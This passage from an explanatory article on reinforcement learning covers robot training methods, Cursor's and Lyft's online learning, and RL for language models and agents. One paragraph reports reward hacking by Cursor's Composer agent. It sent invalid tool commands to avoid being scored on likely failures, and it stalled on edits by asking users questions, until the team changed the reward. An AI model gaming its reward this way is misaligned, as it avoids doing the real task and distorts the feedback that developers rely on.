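The symbol $\mathbb{1}(u<0)$ equals 1 when $u$ is negative and 0 otherwise. With $\tau=0.9$, the loss penalizes an underestimate nine times as much as an overestimate of the same size. If the recorded actions in some situation are worth 0 and 10 equally often, an ordinary average gives 5 and this loss gives 9. The estimate comes close to the value of the best recorded action without considering any unrecorded actions, so the method is called *in-sample*.

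### Corrections from a person

HIL-SERL, which researchers at Berkeley introduced in 2024, puts a person in the training loop. The person first demonstrates the task a few times. The robot then practises while the person watches and takes over with a hand controller when the robot gets stuck. An off-policy algorithm trains on the stored data from both the robot's actions and the person's corrections. The corrections lead the robot to rewards that it would rarely find by itself. The developers trained a separate policy for each task and reported near-perfect success rates after 1 to 2.5 hours of training.

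HIL-SERL takes a lot of the operator's attention. *UniIntervene* (Deng, Gao et al., 2026) tested it on five tasks with one robot arm: picking up an eggplant, inserting a tube, inserting a computer memory module, wiping a whiteboard and folding a towel. HIL-SERL succeeded in 81% of test runs, compared with 54% for a vision-language-action model that only imitated 20 demonstrations per task. The gap was widest for the memory module, at 85% against 10%. But a person controlled the robot for 34.3% of all training steps, and for almost half of those in the towel task.

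Deng and colleagues then automated part of the operator's job. Their system predicts how valuable the robot's situation is and checks whether that value has stalled over the last few steps. If it has, the system searches its memory of earlier interventions for a similar situation that later turned out well, and a recovery policy steers the robot toward that outcome. The share of steps under human control fell on every task, to 14.6% overall. The success rate rose to 88%, but this is only about seven more successes in 100 test runs (20 per task), which could be chance.

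### Marking each action as better or worse

HIL-SERL trains a fairly small network from scratch. Large pretrained models are harder to improve with reinforcement learning, partly because of how they produce movements. Many use *flow matching*, in which the network starts from random numbers and refines them over several steps into a sequence of arm movements. This makes it easy to generate an action but hard to calculate the action's probability, which policy-gradient methods need.

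$\pi^*_{0.6}$ (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes a training method called RECAP that avoids this problem. It was developed at Physical Intelligence, a company that makes general-purpose robot models. RECAP has three steps: run the robot, train a value function on the results, and train the policy with the value function's evaluations as an extra input.

The reward is simple so that it fits almost any task. The robot receives −1 at every step, 0 at the end of a successful episode and a large penalty at the end of a failed one. In a successful episode, the return from any moment is minus the number of steps remaining. The value function learns to predict this return from the camera images, the robot's joint positions and the instruction.

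The value function is trained on Monte Carlo returns, which avoid the bootstrapping errors that could build up over a long episode. The robot moves its joints 50 times a second, so a ten-minute box-assembly episode has 30,000 steps. With Monte Carlo targets, training is ordinary classification, in which the network picks one of 201 ranges for the time remaining. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that a value function that learned from old data in the style of Q-learning could in principle do better, but they found the simpler one very reliable.

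To judge an action, they compare predictions one second apart:

$$A_t=\sum_{i=t}^{t+49}r_i+V(o_{t+50})-V(o_t)$$

Here $o_t$ is the robot's observation at step $t$. Suppose the value function predicts 1,000 steps to go, and 50 steps later it predicts 900. The advantage is −50 − 900 + 1,000 = 50, because the robot made 100 steps' worth of progress in 50. If the later prediction is 980, the advantage is −30.

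Each action then gets a label, "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative", which the policy reads as part of its instructions. Amin and colleagues usually set the threshold so that about 40% of the practice data counts as positive, so the label doesn't quite mean better or worse than expected. For T-shirts and shorts, where the starting policy was reliable but slow, they counted only the best 10%. They always label a person's corrections as positive.

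The policy learns to imitate every recorded action, good or bad, given its mark. In use, the robot always receives the positive mark, so it reproduces the kind of behaviour that went with that mark in training. For example, the recorded behaviour might grip a shirt by the collar 30% of the time and by the sleeve 70% of the time. If 80% of collar grips and 20% of sleeve grips have a positive mark, a policy that receives the positive mark grips the collar with probability

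$$\frac{0.3\times0.8}{0.3\times0.8+0.7\times0.2}\approx 0.63$$

A setting called guidance can increase the shift. Doubling the guidance strength would raise this probability to about 0.87, but very strong guidance makes the robot's movements too aggressive. The improved policy then collects new data, in which collar grips are more common, and the cycle repeats. Each round restarts from the pretrained model and trains on all the data so far, which keeps the policy from drifting.

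### What RECAP achieved

Amin and colleagues measured success rates and *throughput*, the number of successful completions per hour, which depends on both speed and reliability. A robot that takes two minutes per attempt and succeeds 80% of the time completes 24 tasks an hour, while one that takes 90 seconds and succeeds 90% of the time completes 36.

For T-shirts and shorts, each round used 300 episodes collected on four robots, with no corrections. The first round raised the success rate above 90%, and the second mainly made the robot faster. After both rounds, throughput had risen by 50%. For cardboard boxes, each round used 600 autonomous episodes and 360 with corrections. Throughput dropped after the first round, then rose to twice its starting level after the second. Throughput also more than doubled for espresso and for a wider range of laundry, and failures fell by about half. Espresso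 took one round, with 414 autonomous episodes and 429 with corrections.

The final success rates were above 90% on every task except the varied laundry, which was scored on button-up shirts, one of the hardest items. The espresso robot also ran for 13 hours straight, the laundry robot ran for more than two hours in a home it had not seen before, and a factory used some of the boxes for real packaging. These field trials are promising, but they lasted hours, so they show little about how the robots would perform over months of routine work.

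Another experiment tested whether practice can remove one specific mistake, folding a shirt with its collar facing down. After two rounds, the robot succeeded 97% of the time. The main text describes this as learning without human corrections, but the appendix lists 658 corrected episodes for the same experiment, so it is unclear how much the robot learned from reward alone.

On the T-shirt task, Amin and colleagues compared RECAP with two other ways to use the same data and value function. One of them, advantage-weighted regression, imitates recorded actions, weighting each by how good it was. It reached a reasonable success rate, but the policy was slower. They blame the weighting, which effectively throws away much of the data. RECAP keeps the poor actions as examples of what the negative mark means, so they still help train the network.

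The other alternative was a version of PPO, the policy-gradient method, that approximated the probability of an action. It stayed stable only when each update could change the policy very little, and it then hardly improved on the starting policy. But PPO relies on fresh data from the current policy, and here it had to learn from a fixed dataset. The experiment is good evidence against using PPO when robot time is scarce, but it doesn't show how well PPO would work with enough fresh data.

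### Sixteen robots sharing one policy

RECAP alternates between collecting data and training, and produced a separate policy for each task. *Learning while Deploying*, from May 2026, trains one policy for eight tasks while the robots are working. Four tasks involve restocking grocery shelves, freezers and coolers. The other four, which take three to five minutes each, are brewing tea, making fruit juice, mixing a cocktail and packing shoes into a box.

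Wang and colleagues began with 652.5 hours of recordings, about half of which were demonstrations. The rest were runs by older policies and sessions in which a person deliberately explored ways to fail. About a third of the recordings show failures, which plain imitation can't use. They first trained a policy to imitate the demonstrations, then improved it with offline reinforcement learning on all the recordings.

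The only reward is 1 for completing the task. A five-minute run contains 9,000 control steps, so they set the discount factor to 0.9999, which means a reward at the end still counts for 41% of its full value at the first step. The policy issues movements in chunks of 30, which reduces the run to 300 decisions. Offline training used ten-chunk targets, so information about the reward can travel from the end of the run to the start in 30 updates. During live practice they went back to one-chunk targets, possibly because longer ones mix the robot's actions with a person's.

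Wang and colleagues use a value method related to implicit Q-learning. It learns the distribution of values across the recorded actions in a situation and builds its target from one point in that distribution, choosing a higher point when the network is confident and a lower one when it isn't. During offline training, that point was close to the median on average, so the method was only slightly optimistic. When they replaced it with implicit Q-learning's asymmetric loss, the final score on the long tasks fell from 0.91 to 0.78.

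The policy learns from the value network's slope, which shows how a small adjustment to a movement would change the predicted return. A technique called adjoint matching converts this slope into a target for each refinement step of the flow-matching network, and a penalty keeps the policy close to the one trained to imitate the demonstrations.

In the live stage, 16 two-armed robots practised for four hours, producing about 60 robot-hours of data. People stepped in when a robot needed correcting. A finished episode typically reached the training computers in 41 seconds, and an updated policy reached the robots in 38 seconds. The table shows averages calculated from the individual task scores.

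| Method | Grocery tasks | Long tasks | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of demonstrations | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| Imitation with human corrections | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| RECAP, adapted to eight tasks | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Learning while Deploying, offline stage only | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Learning while Deploying, after live practice | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.95 |

Offline training on existing recordings accounts for 0.12 of the rise from 0.76 to 0.95, and the 60 robot-hours of practice account for the other 0.07. On the long tasks, the two stages contributed about equally.

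The scores for the two groups of tasks also measure different things. A grocery run either succeeds or fails. A long task has five to eight steps, and trained raters score each step 1 if the robot completed it cleanly, 0.5 if it needed one retry or did it slightly imperfectly, and 0 if it failed. The task's score is the average. A robot that does everything right except pour the tea still scores well, so a score of 0.91 doesn't mean that 91% of runs produced tea. If a task had six steps and each went cleanly 91% of the time, independently of the others, only 57% of runs would be clean from start to finish. At 68% per step, only 10% would be, so the improvement in complete runs may be larger than the scores suggest.

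The table compares RECAP and Wang and colleagues' method as complete training recipes, so it can't show which algorithm is better. Wang and colleagues gave RECAP two rounds of about 60 robot-hours, but they didn't train it on the 316 hours of older runs and deliberate failures that their own method used. They also used a single threshold for what counts as a good action across all eight tasks, whereas the original RECAP sets one for each task.

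### Ninety-six robots learning from their own successes

Correcting robots by hand takes more labor as a fleet grows, because each operator can watch only a few machines. In *Learning from Fleet Experience* (October 2026), Yu, Yu and colleagues try to remove this labor. With their method, Collective Experience Learning, robots pool their practice runs, and a shared policy learns to imitate the actions in the successful ones only, without a value function.

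Failures instead determine which successes the policy trains on most. When a run fails, the system takes up to three seconds of video and joint positions from shortly before the end. It searches successful runs from any robot for the ten most similar stretches, allowing for some difference in speed, and samples them more often in training. If robots keep dropping the lid of a phone box, the policy trains on more examples of robots placing it correctly.

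Yu and colleagues tested five tasks: arranging flowers, folding T-shirts, setting up a phone charger, assembling a stool and packing a phone with its accessories into a box. They ran 120 trials of each policy on two robots that had not supplied training data. Average success across the tasks rose from 81.0% to 97.3%. Success at phone packaging, which takes two to three minutes, rose from 79.2% to 98.3% with 96 robots, as failures fell from 25 to 2 in 120 trials. Six people operating the same robots by remote control succeeded 75% of the time on average, though one succeeded 5 times in 20 and two succeeded 19 times.

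The size of the fleet mattered a great deal. The table shows phone packaging, starting each time from the policy with 79.2% success.

| Robots practising | Success after training (%) |
|---|---|
| 4 | 50.8 |
| 8 | 70.8 |
| 16 | 86.7 |
| 32 | 92.5 |
| 64 | 95.0 |
| 96 | 98.3 |

With four or eight robots, practice made the policy worse. Yu and colleagues suggest that small fleets didn't collect enough varied successes to match the failures. Because each robot practised for the same time, larger fleets also had more data, and the experiment can't separate the benefit of more robots from that of more data. Even with 16 robots, a policy that simply imitated its own successes, with no search for similar ones, reached only 64.2%, which was below where it started.

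Other methods scored lower on phone packaging, but they had far less data. The researchers' version of RECAP scored 75.0% after one round of improvement on 1,436 episodes, while the 96 robots produced 9,834 episodes in one day. A reinforcement learning method that used one robot, about 40 complete episodes and frequent human corrections reached 85.0%. It improved the policy far more per episode than the fleet did, but it required an expert's time.

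With so many robots, a fault occurred somewhere in the fleet every 22 minutes on average during the main run. The system restarted only the affected robots, so the fleet lost 1.3% of total robot time to faults. Yu and colleagues estimate that waiting for every robot to finish an episode before each update would have cut the number of episodes by two-thirds, mostly because pauses and task times varied.

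### The work that people still do

All three systems start with human demonstrations. *Learning while Deploying* used 336.6 hours of them for eight tasks, in addition to those used to pretrain the model. In the phone-packaging experiment, a policy trained to imitate demonstrations succeeded 1.7% of the time, and human corrections raised this to 79.2% before the fleet began learning from its own practice. Most of the improvement therefore came from people, and the fleet's practice made the policy dependable.

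Corrections are useful mainly for large mistakes. Amin and colleagues explain that taking over interrupts the robot, that even experts correct inconsistently, and that corrections can't improve subtle qualities such as speed. They used no corrections for T-shirts because the robot had become nearly as fast as the expert and was hard to correct.

People also judge success and reset the scene in both RECAP and Collective Experience Learning. The 96 robots finished about 24 episodes a minute, and after each one a person labelled the result and prepared the table again. If that took one minute per episode, it would require 24 people working constantly. Collective Experience Learning removes the need for skilled operators during practice, but the remaining labour grows with the number of robots. Amin and colleagues suggest that robots could eventually reset their own scenes, and earlier research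 has explored ways to automate the labelling.

### Why so much of this looks like supervised learning

RECAP's value function is a classifier, and its policy imitates labelled examples. Collective Experience Learning is imitation learning on cleverly chosen examples. *Learning while Deploying* is the closest to conventional reinforcement learning because it bootstraps its value estimates, but it also fits its policy to computed targets and keeps that policy close to one trained by imitation.

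This resemblance is partly a mathematical fact. Suppose the return is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and $J$ is the policy's probability of success. Yu and colleagues show that

$$\nabla_\theta J = J\;\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid o_t)\;\Big|\;\text{success}\right]$$

The expression in brackets gives the direction of the policy gradient, which is also the direction the parameters move when the policy imitates its own successful episodes. Imitating successes is therefore a form of reinforcement learning, as long as the episodes come from the current policy. In practice, the stored episodes also include some from earlier versions of the policy, which may be one reason plain imitation of successes did so badly with 16 robots.

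The same analysis suggests why it helps to concentrate on weak points. In a simplified task made of independent steps, the benefit of training on a successful example of a step grows with the square of that step's failure rate. Training on an example of a step that fails 20% of the time therefore helps 100 times as much as training on an example of one that fails 2% of the time. In practice, one network controls all the steps, so they aren't independent and the ratio is only a rough guide.

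### Hidden state remains

Amin and colleagues note in a footnote that they treat the current observation as the full state, which isn't correct in general. The policies in the other two systems also act on the current images, joint positions and instruction, without a record of earlier events.

The shortcut works because most of the progress in these tasks is visible, as with a half-folded shirt. It can fail when something important is hidden. For example, once the espresso robot has locked the coffee holder into the machine, its cameras can't show whether it pressed the coffee down properly. If the coffee then flows too fast, the predicted time to success may rise sharply, and RECAP may label whatever the robot was doing then as negative, although the mistake happened earlier. Before it moves, $\pi^*_{0.6}$ generates a short description of the next sub-task, such as picking up the cup. But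 it generates that text from the current observation too, so the text can't serve as a memory.

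## Online services and language models, where interaction is cheap

Robots that handle everyday objects need a person to reset the scene after each attempt. Online services avoid this because their users supply the next situation and the reward, for example by accepting or rejecting a suggestion. Language models can practise on written problems without any users. Companies now use reinforcement learning in everyday products of both kinds, online services and language models.

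### Code suggestions with an immediate reward

The Tab feature of the code editor Cursor suggests the programmer's next edit, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. The model runs whenever someone types a character or moves the cursor, and handles more than 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* how the company uses this traffic to train the model.

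Cursor wanted to show programmers fewer unwanted suggestions. Sometimes no model could know what the programmer will do next, so it is best to show nothing. GitHub Copilot, a competing product, apparently filtered its suggestions with a separate small statistical model, which had 11 inputs and blocked any suggestion scoring below 15%. Cursor instead trained the suggestion model itself to show nothing when a suggestion was unlikely to help.

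In a simplified version of Cursor's reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the programmer would accept a suggestion with probability $p$, showing it earns on average

$$0.75p-0.25(1-p)=p-0.25$$

This is positive only when $p$ is above 25%, so a reward-maximising policy shows only suggestions with at least that chance. The real reward also depends on the suggestion's size and on whether the model can jump to another place in the code and suggest more.

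Cursor uses a policy-gradient method, which needs data from the current policy, so it releases new versions to its users throughout the day. Releasing a version and collecting the data for the next update takes 1.5 to 2 hours. At 400 million requests a day, that is 25 to 33 million requests per cycle. Cursor makes 10 million decisions in 36 minutes, while a heating controller would take 285 years to make that many.

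Heavy traffic also lets a service detect small improvements quickly. If a new version raises the acceptance rate from 30% to 30.3%, a standard test needs about 370,000 suggestions from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Cursor would have enough data in about half an hour if one request in ten led to a suggestion.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, programmers accepted roughly as many suggestions as before and rejected far fewer. These are the company's own figures, and its announcement doesn't give the acceptance rate or the details of the comparison.

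### Matching drivers to riders

A code suggestion has little effect on the next request, but a taxi ride moves a car across the city and changes which riders it can serve next. *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders* (Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues, 2023) describes how the ride service Lyft learns to account for this effect.

Every few seconds, Lyft collects the waiting requests and available drivers, scores each possible pair, and finds the set of pairs with the highest total score. Sending the closest available driver to each rider in turn can increase total driving time. Suppose driver A is 3 minutes from rider 1 and 10 from rider 2, while driver B is 2 minutes from rider 1 and 5 from rider 2. Sending B to rider 1 and A to rider 2 takes 12 minutes of driving in total, while sending A to rider 1 and B to rider 2 takes 8.

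Lyft's learned value function, $V$, predicts how much a driver at a given place and time will earn over the following hours. Leaving out cancellations, the score of a trip is

$$r+\gamma^{d}\,V(s')-V(s)$$

where $r$ is the fare, $d$ is the trip's duration, $s$ is the driver's current place and time, and $s'$ is the destination and arrival time. If drivers at the current location can expect $200, a $20 trip to an area with a discounted value of $180 scores 0. A $15 trip to an area with a discounted value of $210 scores 25, so it is the better match despite the lower fare.

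The system learns $V$ by bootstrapping and updates it after every match. It records a reward of 0 every four seconds for a waiting driver, so the estimated value falls where drivers sit idle. Over New Year's in Miami, when drivers were scarce, the estimates rose above those of the previous week and later came back down. Earlier learned systems for ride services trained on historical data and then kept their value estimates fixed for a week or so.

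Lyft's system uses reinforcement learning but not deep learning. Its value function is a weighted sum of entries for map squares, times of day and vehicle types. Azagirre and colleagues considered neural networks suitable for the problem but not transparent enough for such a critical part of the business. They also treat each driver as a separate agent, because a whole city has too many possible assignments for a single agent.

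Testing was difficult because Lyft's riders share the same drivers. If the team had given each version to a random half of riders, as companies usually do, any improvement in where the new algorithm placed drivers would have helped the other half too. The team instead ran *switchback* tests, which turned the new algorithm on and off for everyone in a region. If a period used the new algorithm one week, the same period used the old one the next week. Most measures took two to three hours to settle after each switch, so the team needed periods longer than four hours and discarded data from around each switch.

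The tests lasted about a month and covered most of Lyft's US cities. With the new algorithm, the share of requests for which Lyft found no driver fell by 13%, rider cancellations fell by 3%, and five-star ratings rose by 1%. Lyft estimated the additional revenue at more than $30 million a year, and in late 2021 it introduced the algorithm everywhere it operated. The revenue figure comes from Lyft's internal models, and nearly all of the researchers worked there, but the switchback design is good and the measures agree.

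Lyft's project took almost two years, partly because people were reluctant to trust a system that changes itself. Sébastien Martin, who worked on it, gave an example in Kellogg Insight's *At Their Best, Self-Learning Algorithms Can Be a “Win-Win-Win”* (2023). If the pricing team runs an experiment while the matching algorithm is also changing, it can't easily tell which change caused the result. Uber has also described online learning as difficult in ride-hailing, because its decisions affect where people go and stability is a primary concern.

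### What a quick reward leaves out

Both services have plenty of traffic, get rewards soon after each decision, and lose little from a bad one. A poor suggestion wastes a moment of a programmer's time, and a poor match wastes a few minutes. The companies can therefore let the algorithm explore with real customers more freely than a hospital could with patients.

Quick rewards also remove most of the credit assignment problem. Each Cursor Tab reward depends on a single suggestion, so the task is a contextual bandit, with a horizon of one. It needs no value function, so bootstrapping errors can't build up. Lyft still needs a value function, but it collects a fare at the end of each trip, so every update includes a real reward.

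Hidden state remains, since neither company knows what its users intend. Cursor copes because showing nothing is always a safe option.

A one-step reward is useful only to the extent that it tracks what the company wants. Suppose programmers accept 40% of code suggestions in one style and 35% in another, and each accepted suggestion saves 5 seconds. If one in a hundred accepted suggestions in the first style contains a bug that takes 20 minutes to fix, and the second style has no such bugs, the first wastes an average of 2.8 seconds of the programmer's time per suggestion shown, while the second saves 1.75. Training on acceptance would still favour the first style, because the bug appears long after the reward is given.

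Cursor faced a version of this problem when it applied the same approach to Composer, a coding agent that reads files, runs commands and edits code over many steps. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a system that turns users' reactions into rewards and can release a new version every five hours, after checking it on a set of test tasks. In a comparison with real users, the share of edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response time fell by 10.3%. Whether an edit stays in the code is a better measure of its value than whether someone accepted it, but it takes longer to observe.

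Composer also found ways to avoid bad rewards. At first, the training system discarded examples with invalid tool commands, so the model learned to send invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. The team fixed this by counting those examples as failures. Later, the model learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. The share of responses with edits fell steeply until the team noticed and changed the reward.

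Composer usually gets feedback from users within an hour. The researchers expect agents to take on longer tasks, with several hours between user responses. Rewards would then be rarer but more informative, because the user would be judging a finished result.

### Rewards from checkable answers

In the early 2020s, developers of language models began adding a stage of reinforcement learning after pretraining, in which a second network trained on people's preferences scored the model's answers. A newer method replaces most of that scoring with automatic checks, using problems such as maths questions with known solutions or programming tasks with tests. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, was the first paper to describe openly a leading model trained this way.

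The model writes several attempts at the same question, and a program gives each one a reward of 1 or 0. DeepSeek's algorithm, called GRPO, then compares each attempt with the group:

$$A_i=R_i-\frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G}R_j$$

Here $R_i$ is the reward of attempt $i$, $G$ is the number of attempts, and $A_i$ is the advantage, which applies to every token in the attempt. If 4 of 16 attempts are right, each right attempt gets an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25. The policy-gradient update makes the tokens in the right attempts more likely and those in the wrong attempts less likely. If all 16 attempts are right or all are wrong, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the question. Developers therefore need questions that are neither too easy nor too hard.

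GRPO doesn't train a value function. It uses the average reward of a group of answers to the same prompt as the baseline instead. The target is the reward each answer received, so a 20,000-token answer doesn't involve 20,000 bootstrapped updates.

DeepSeek trained a first model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning straight after pretraining, with rewards only for correct answers and the required format. It reasoned well but its text was hard to read and mixed languages. For DeepSeek-R1 itself, the company used four stages, which *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey that now covers later models as well, describes:

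1. The model imitated a few thousand examples of readable reasoning.
2. It trained by reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, with rules that rewarded accuracy, format and consistent language.
3. It generated many answers, and DeepSeek mixed the best with other material, about 800,000 examples in all, for the model to imitate.
4. It trained by reinforcement learning on all kinds of requests, with a preference network scoring the answers that no rule could check.

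DeepSeek-R1 therefore alternated supervised learning with reinforcement learning, much as robot developers do.

### Why language models avoid the usual obstacles

Pretraining largely solves exploration. A network that picked tokens at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 would produce a particular 20-token answer once in $10^{100}$ attempts. If a pretrained model solves a hard question 5% of the time, 16 attempts have a 56% chance of including at least one success.

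Written tasks also restart instantly, so the model can attempt the same question many times from exactly the same starting point, and computers can run the attempts in parallel. A heating controller, by contrast, can't repeat a cold Monday morning to compare two valve settings. A failed attempt at a written task uses only computing time, so the model can explore freely.

The transcript also holds most of the state. At every token, the model can read the question and everything it has written so far, so it needs little separate memory. The correct answer is hidden from the model but available to the checking program, so it is a form of privileged information used only in training.

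Training also resembles real use more closely than it does for robots. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain that developers can reproduce a programmer's computer quite faithfully, but that the person using it is much harder to simulate. For other computer tasks, developers have to build the training environment by hand. According to an article in the newsletter Big Technology, teaching a model to use banking websites involves copying almost every step a customer might take. One expert cited in the article thinks such training generalises to unfamiliar situations only to a limited extent.

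By 2026 this kind of training was standard at the leading laboratories. SemiAnalysis, an industry research firm, reported that OpenAI had built its o1, o3 and GPT-5 series on a single pretrained model, GPT-4o, and that for 18 months its gains came from training after pretraining, mainly more reinforcement learning. xAI published a chart in July 2025 suggesting that it had used about as much computing power on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as on pretraining.

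### How much a model learns per unit of computing

Interaction with text is fast and low-risk, but it uses a lot of computing. Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, estimated in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) that reinforcement learning gives a model 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information per unit of computing than pretraining does.

In pretraining, with a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 tokens, the correct next token provides at most about 16 bits of information. Ord estimates that it provides about 3 bits for most of training, once the model can predict much of the text. As a rough check, Ord notes that GPT-4's parameters have about 3 bits of storage per token of training data. A right-or-wrong reward provides at most 1 bit, as in the earlier photograph classifier example, and it arrives only after the whole attempt. The table applies Ord's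 estimate of 3 bits per token to attempts of different lengths.

| Type of task | Tokens per attempt | Most information per token (bits) | Pretraining's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short maths problem | 500 | 0.002 | 1,500 times |
| Hard competition problem | 10,000 | 0.0001 | 30,000 times |
| Long agent task | 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | 3,000,000 times |

If the model already succeeds 99% of the time, each attempt provides only about 0.08 bits of information, so making it more reliable requires a particularly large number of attempts.

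Ord acknowledges that these are upper limits on what a model could learn, and says little about what it does learn. Scores for partial success could provide more than 1 bit. The information also differs in value, since knowing whether an attempt worked is always relevant to the task, while much of the text on the internet is of little use. The large improvements from reinforcement learning suggest that counting bits misses much of this value. Ord's own explanation is that reinforcement learning teaches narrow skills very well but adds less breadth than pretraining, so models may gain fewer abilities that nobody trained for.

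### Ord's scaling comparison

In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, also from 2025, Ord used OpenAI's published charts to compare the gains from training a model longer with reinforcement learning and from letting the finished model write longer reasoning. The charts show scores on AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. Using 100 times as much computing for reasoning raised the score from about 20% to 80%. Using 100 times as much for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%, so going from 20% to 80% would take about 10,000 times as much.

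Training curves for o1 and o3 supported the estimate, rising from about 26% to 88% as training increased 10,000-fold. Earlier research suggested that 100 times more pretraining, roughly the step from one GPT generation to the next, improves performance about as much as 1,000 times more reasoning. Combining the two, Ord estimated that a similar step would take about 1,000,000 times more reinforcement learning.

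The early gains required little extra computing because reinforcement learning started with so little. If it used 1% as much computing as pretraining, a tenfold increase would raise the total used in training by about 9%. Once it uses as much as pretraining, a tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord therefore expected room for one or two more tenfold increases that would add little to the total, and thought further progress would depend mostly on longer reasoning, which takes extra computing every time someone uses the model. In one comparison, a reasoning model used about 30 times as many tokens as the model it probably came from.

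### Replies to the estimates

Ord suggested that the shortage of information fits the poor scaling, but a fixed shortage can't explain it. Suppose scores rise with the logarithm of computing, $C$, and reinforcement learning gets 10,000 times less information from each unit. Then

$$\text{score}=a+b\log_{10}\frac{C}{10{,}000}=(a-4b)+b\log_{10}C$$

The constant factor lowers the whole curve by $4b$ but does not change its slope, $b$. Ord's scaling estimate is about the slope, which would be lower only if reinforcement learning became less efficient as training continued.

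Longer answers make reinforcement learning gain less from added computing. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's average answer grew from about 500 tokens to about 9,000, roughly in proportion to the amount of training. If length keeps growing this way, total computing rises with the square of the number of training steps, so 100 times more computing allows only 10 times more steps. Performance then rises half as steeply with the logarithm of computing, and a gain that takes 100 times more pretraining would take 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. That is a large increase, but much smaller than Ord's factor of 1,000,000.

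Some of the remaining gap may come from a shortage of good tasks. A model that practises repeatedly on a limited set learns things that don't help on other problems. When reinforcement learning was a small part of the budget, developers could add computing power more easily than they could write new tasks. Now that the computing is expensive, they have more reason to invest in tasks, which could make the slope steeper.

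Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that reinforcement learning helps largely by making longer reasoning useful, but questions how long the extra cost lasts. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 each year. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to reach 27% in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December. After allowing for the newer model's higher price per token, the cost fell about threefold in eight months, or about fivefold a year. The group adds that small, cheap models tend to be more brittle than their benchmark scores suggest, so the real decline may be slower.

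Epoch AI also considers the evidence for the 10,000-fold figure thin. Ord read slopes from a few points on charts with little detail, and OpenAI had little reason to use computing power efficiently while reinforcement learning was a small expense. In one study at much smaller scale, a different algorithm had more than twice GRPO's slope. Better algorithms and more varied tasks have probably raised the returns since o1 and o3, although laboratories rarely publish the training curves needed to check this. Ord seems right about the direction of the effect for the models in the charts, but its size is much less certain, and the forecast based on that size is weaker still.

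### Credit assignment returns with agents

A language model can answer a question without interacting with anything else, but a language-model agent also searches the web, runs code or edits files, and each action returns new text. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers on credit assignment for language models, gives typical sizes for these tasks. A turn is one response from the model, followed by the result of its action.

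| Task | Turns | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| School maths problems | 1 | 200–800 |
| Competition maths | 1 | 10,000–30,000 or more |
| Household or shopping tasks in text | 5–20 | 5,000–30,000 |
| Using websites | 10–30 | 30,000–100,000 |
| Fixing bugs in real software | 20–100 or more | 100,000–500,000 or more |
| Operating a whole computer | 50–100 | 200,000–1,000,000 |

If an agent trained with GRPO makes a fatal mistake at turn 3 and then takes 60 sensible actions, the update makes the sensible actions less likely too. Their probability recovers only if they also appear in enough successful attempts. Zhang cites experiments in which agents trained on a single final reward ended up repeating safe but useless behaviour.

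On written problems, researchers can directly measure how much each step contributes to success. The VinePPO method restarts the model from the middle of an answer, samples several continuations, and uses the share that succeed to estimate the value of that point. If 2 of 8 continuations succeed before a reasoning step and 6 of 8 succeed after it, the step raised the chance of success by about 0.5. Developers can't restart an agent this way after it has changed a database or sent a message unless they saved the state of the whole environment.

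Hidden state is a problem here too, because an agent sees the results of its database queries but not the rest of the database, and a website may change between visits. An action that looks bad afterwards, such as a search that found nothing, may have been the best choice given what the agent knew. Zhang notes that most current methods don't separate bad decisions from missing information. Intermediate steps are also hard to check. A program can often verify a line of algebra, but the value of a search query depends on what it finds.

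One remedy, SWEET-RL, resembles the privileged value functions that engineers use with simulators. It trains a network to score each of the agent's turns using the correct answer and the rest of the conversation, neither of which the agent sees.

### Credit methods from autumn 2026

*Self-Credit* (Yin, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which the agent identifies its own important turns. When its history gets too long, the agent writes a summary and lists the turns that supplied key evidence. The training system then compares attempts at the same question. A cited turn that recurs only in successful attempts gets extra credit, one that recurs only in failures gets a larger penalty, and one that appears in both gets no adjustment. Without this comparison, an agent rewarded for its own citations could simply cite everything.

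They tested it on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of questions that take many searches to answer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over three runs, for models with 8 billion and 32 billion parameters. ECHO, the strongest competing method, also gives credit to turns that the model selects, but learns only from successful attempts.

| Method | 8 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|
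| No reinforcement learning | 3.6 | 10.8 |
| GRPO | 27.7 | 33.3 |
| ECHO | 32.1 | 41.4 |
| Self-Credit | 40.6 | 47.0 |

The test had only 83 questions, so Self-Credit's lead over ECHO is about seven questions for the smaller model and fewer than five for the larger. The gain over GRPO is bigger, but it also includes the benefit of summarising a long history. Removing the penalty for repeated failures lowered the larger model's score to 34.9%, below ECHO's, so the extra credit for success did not help by itself.

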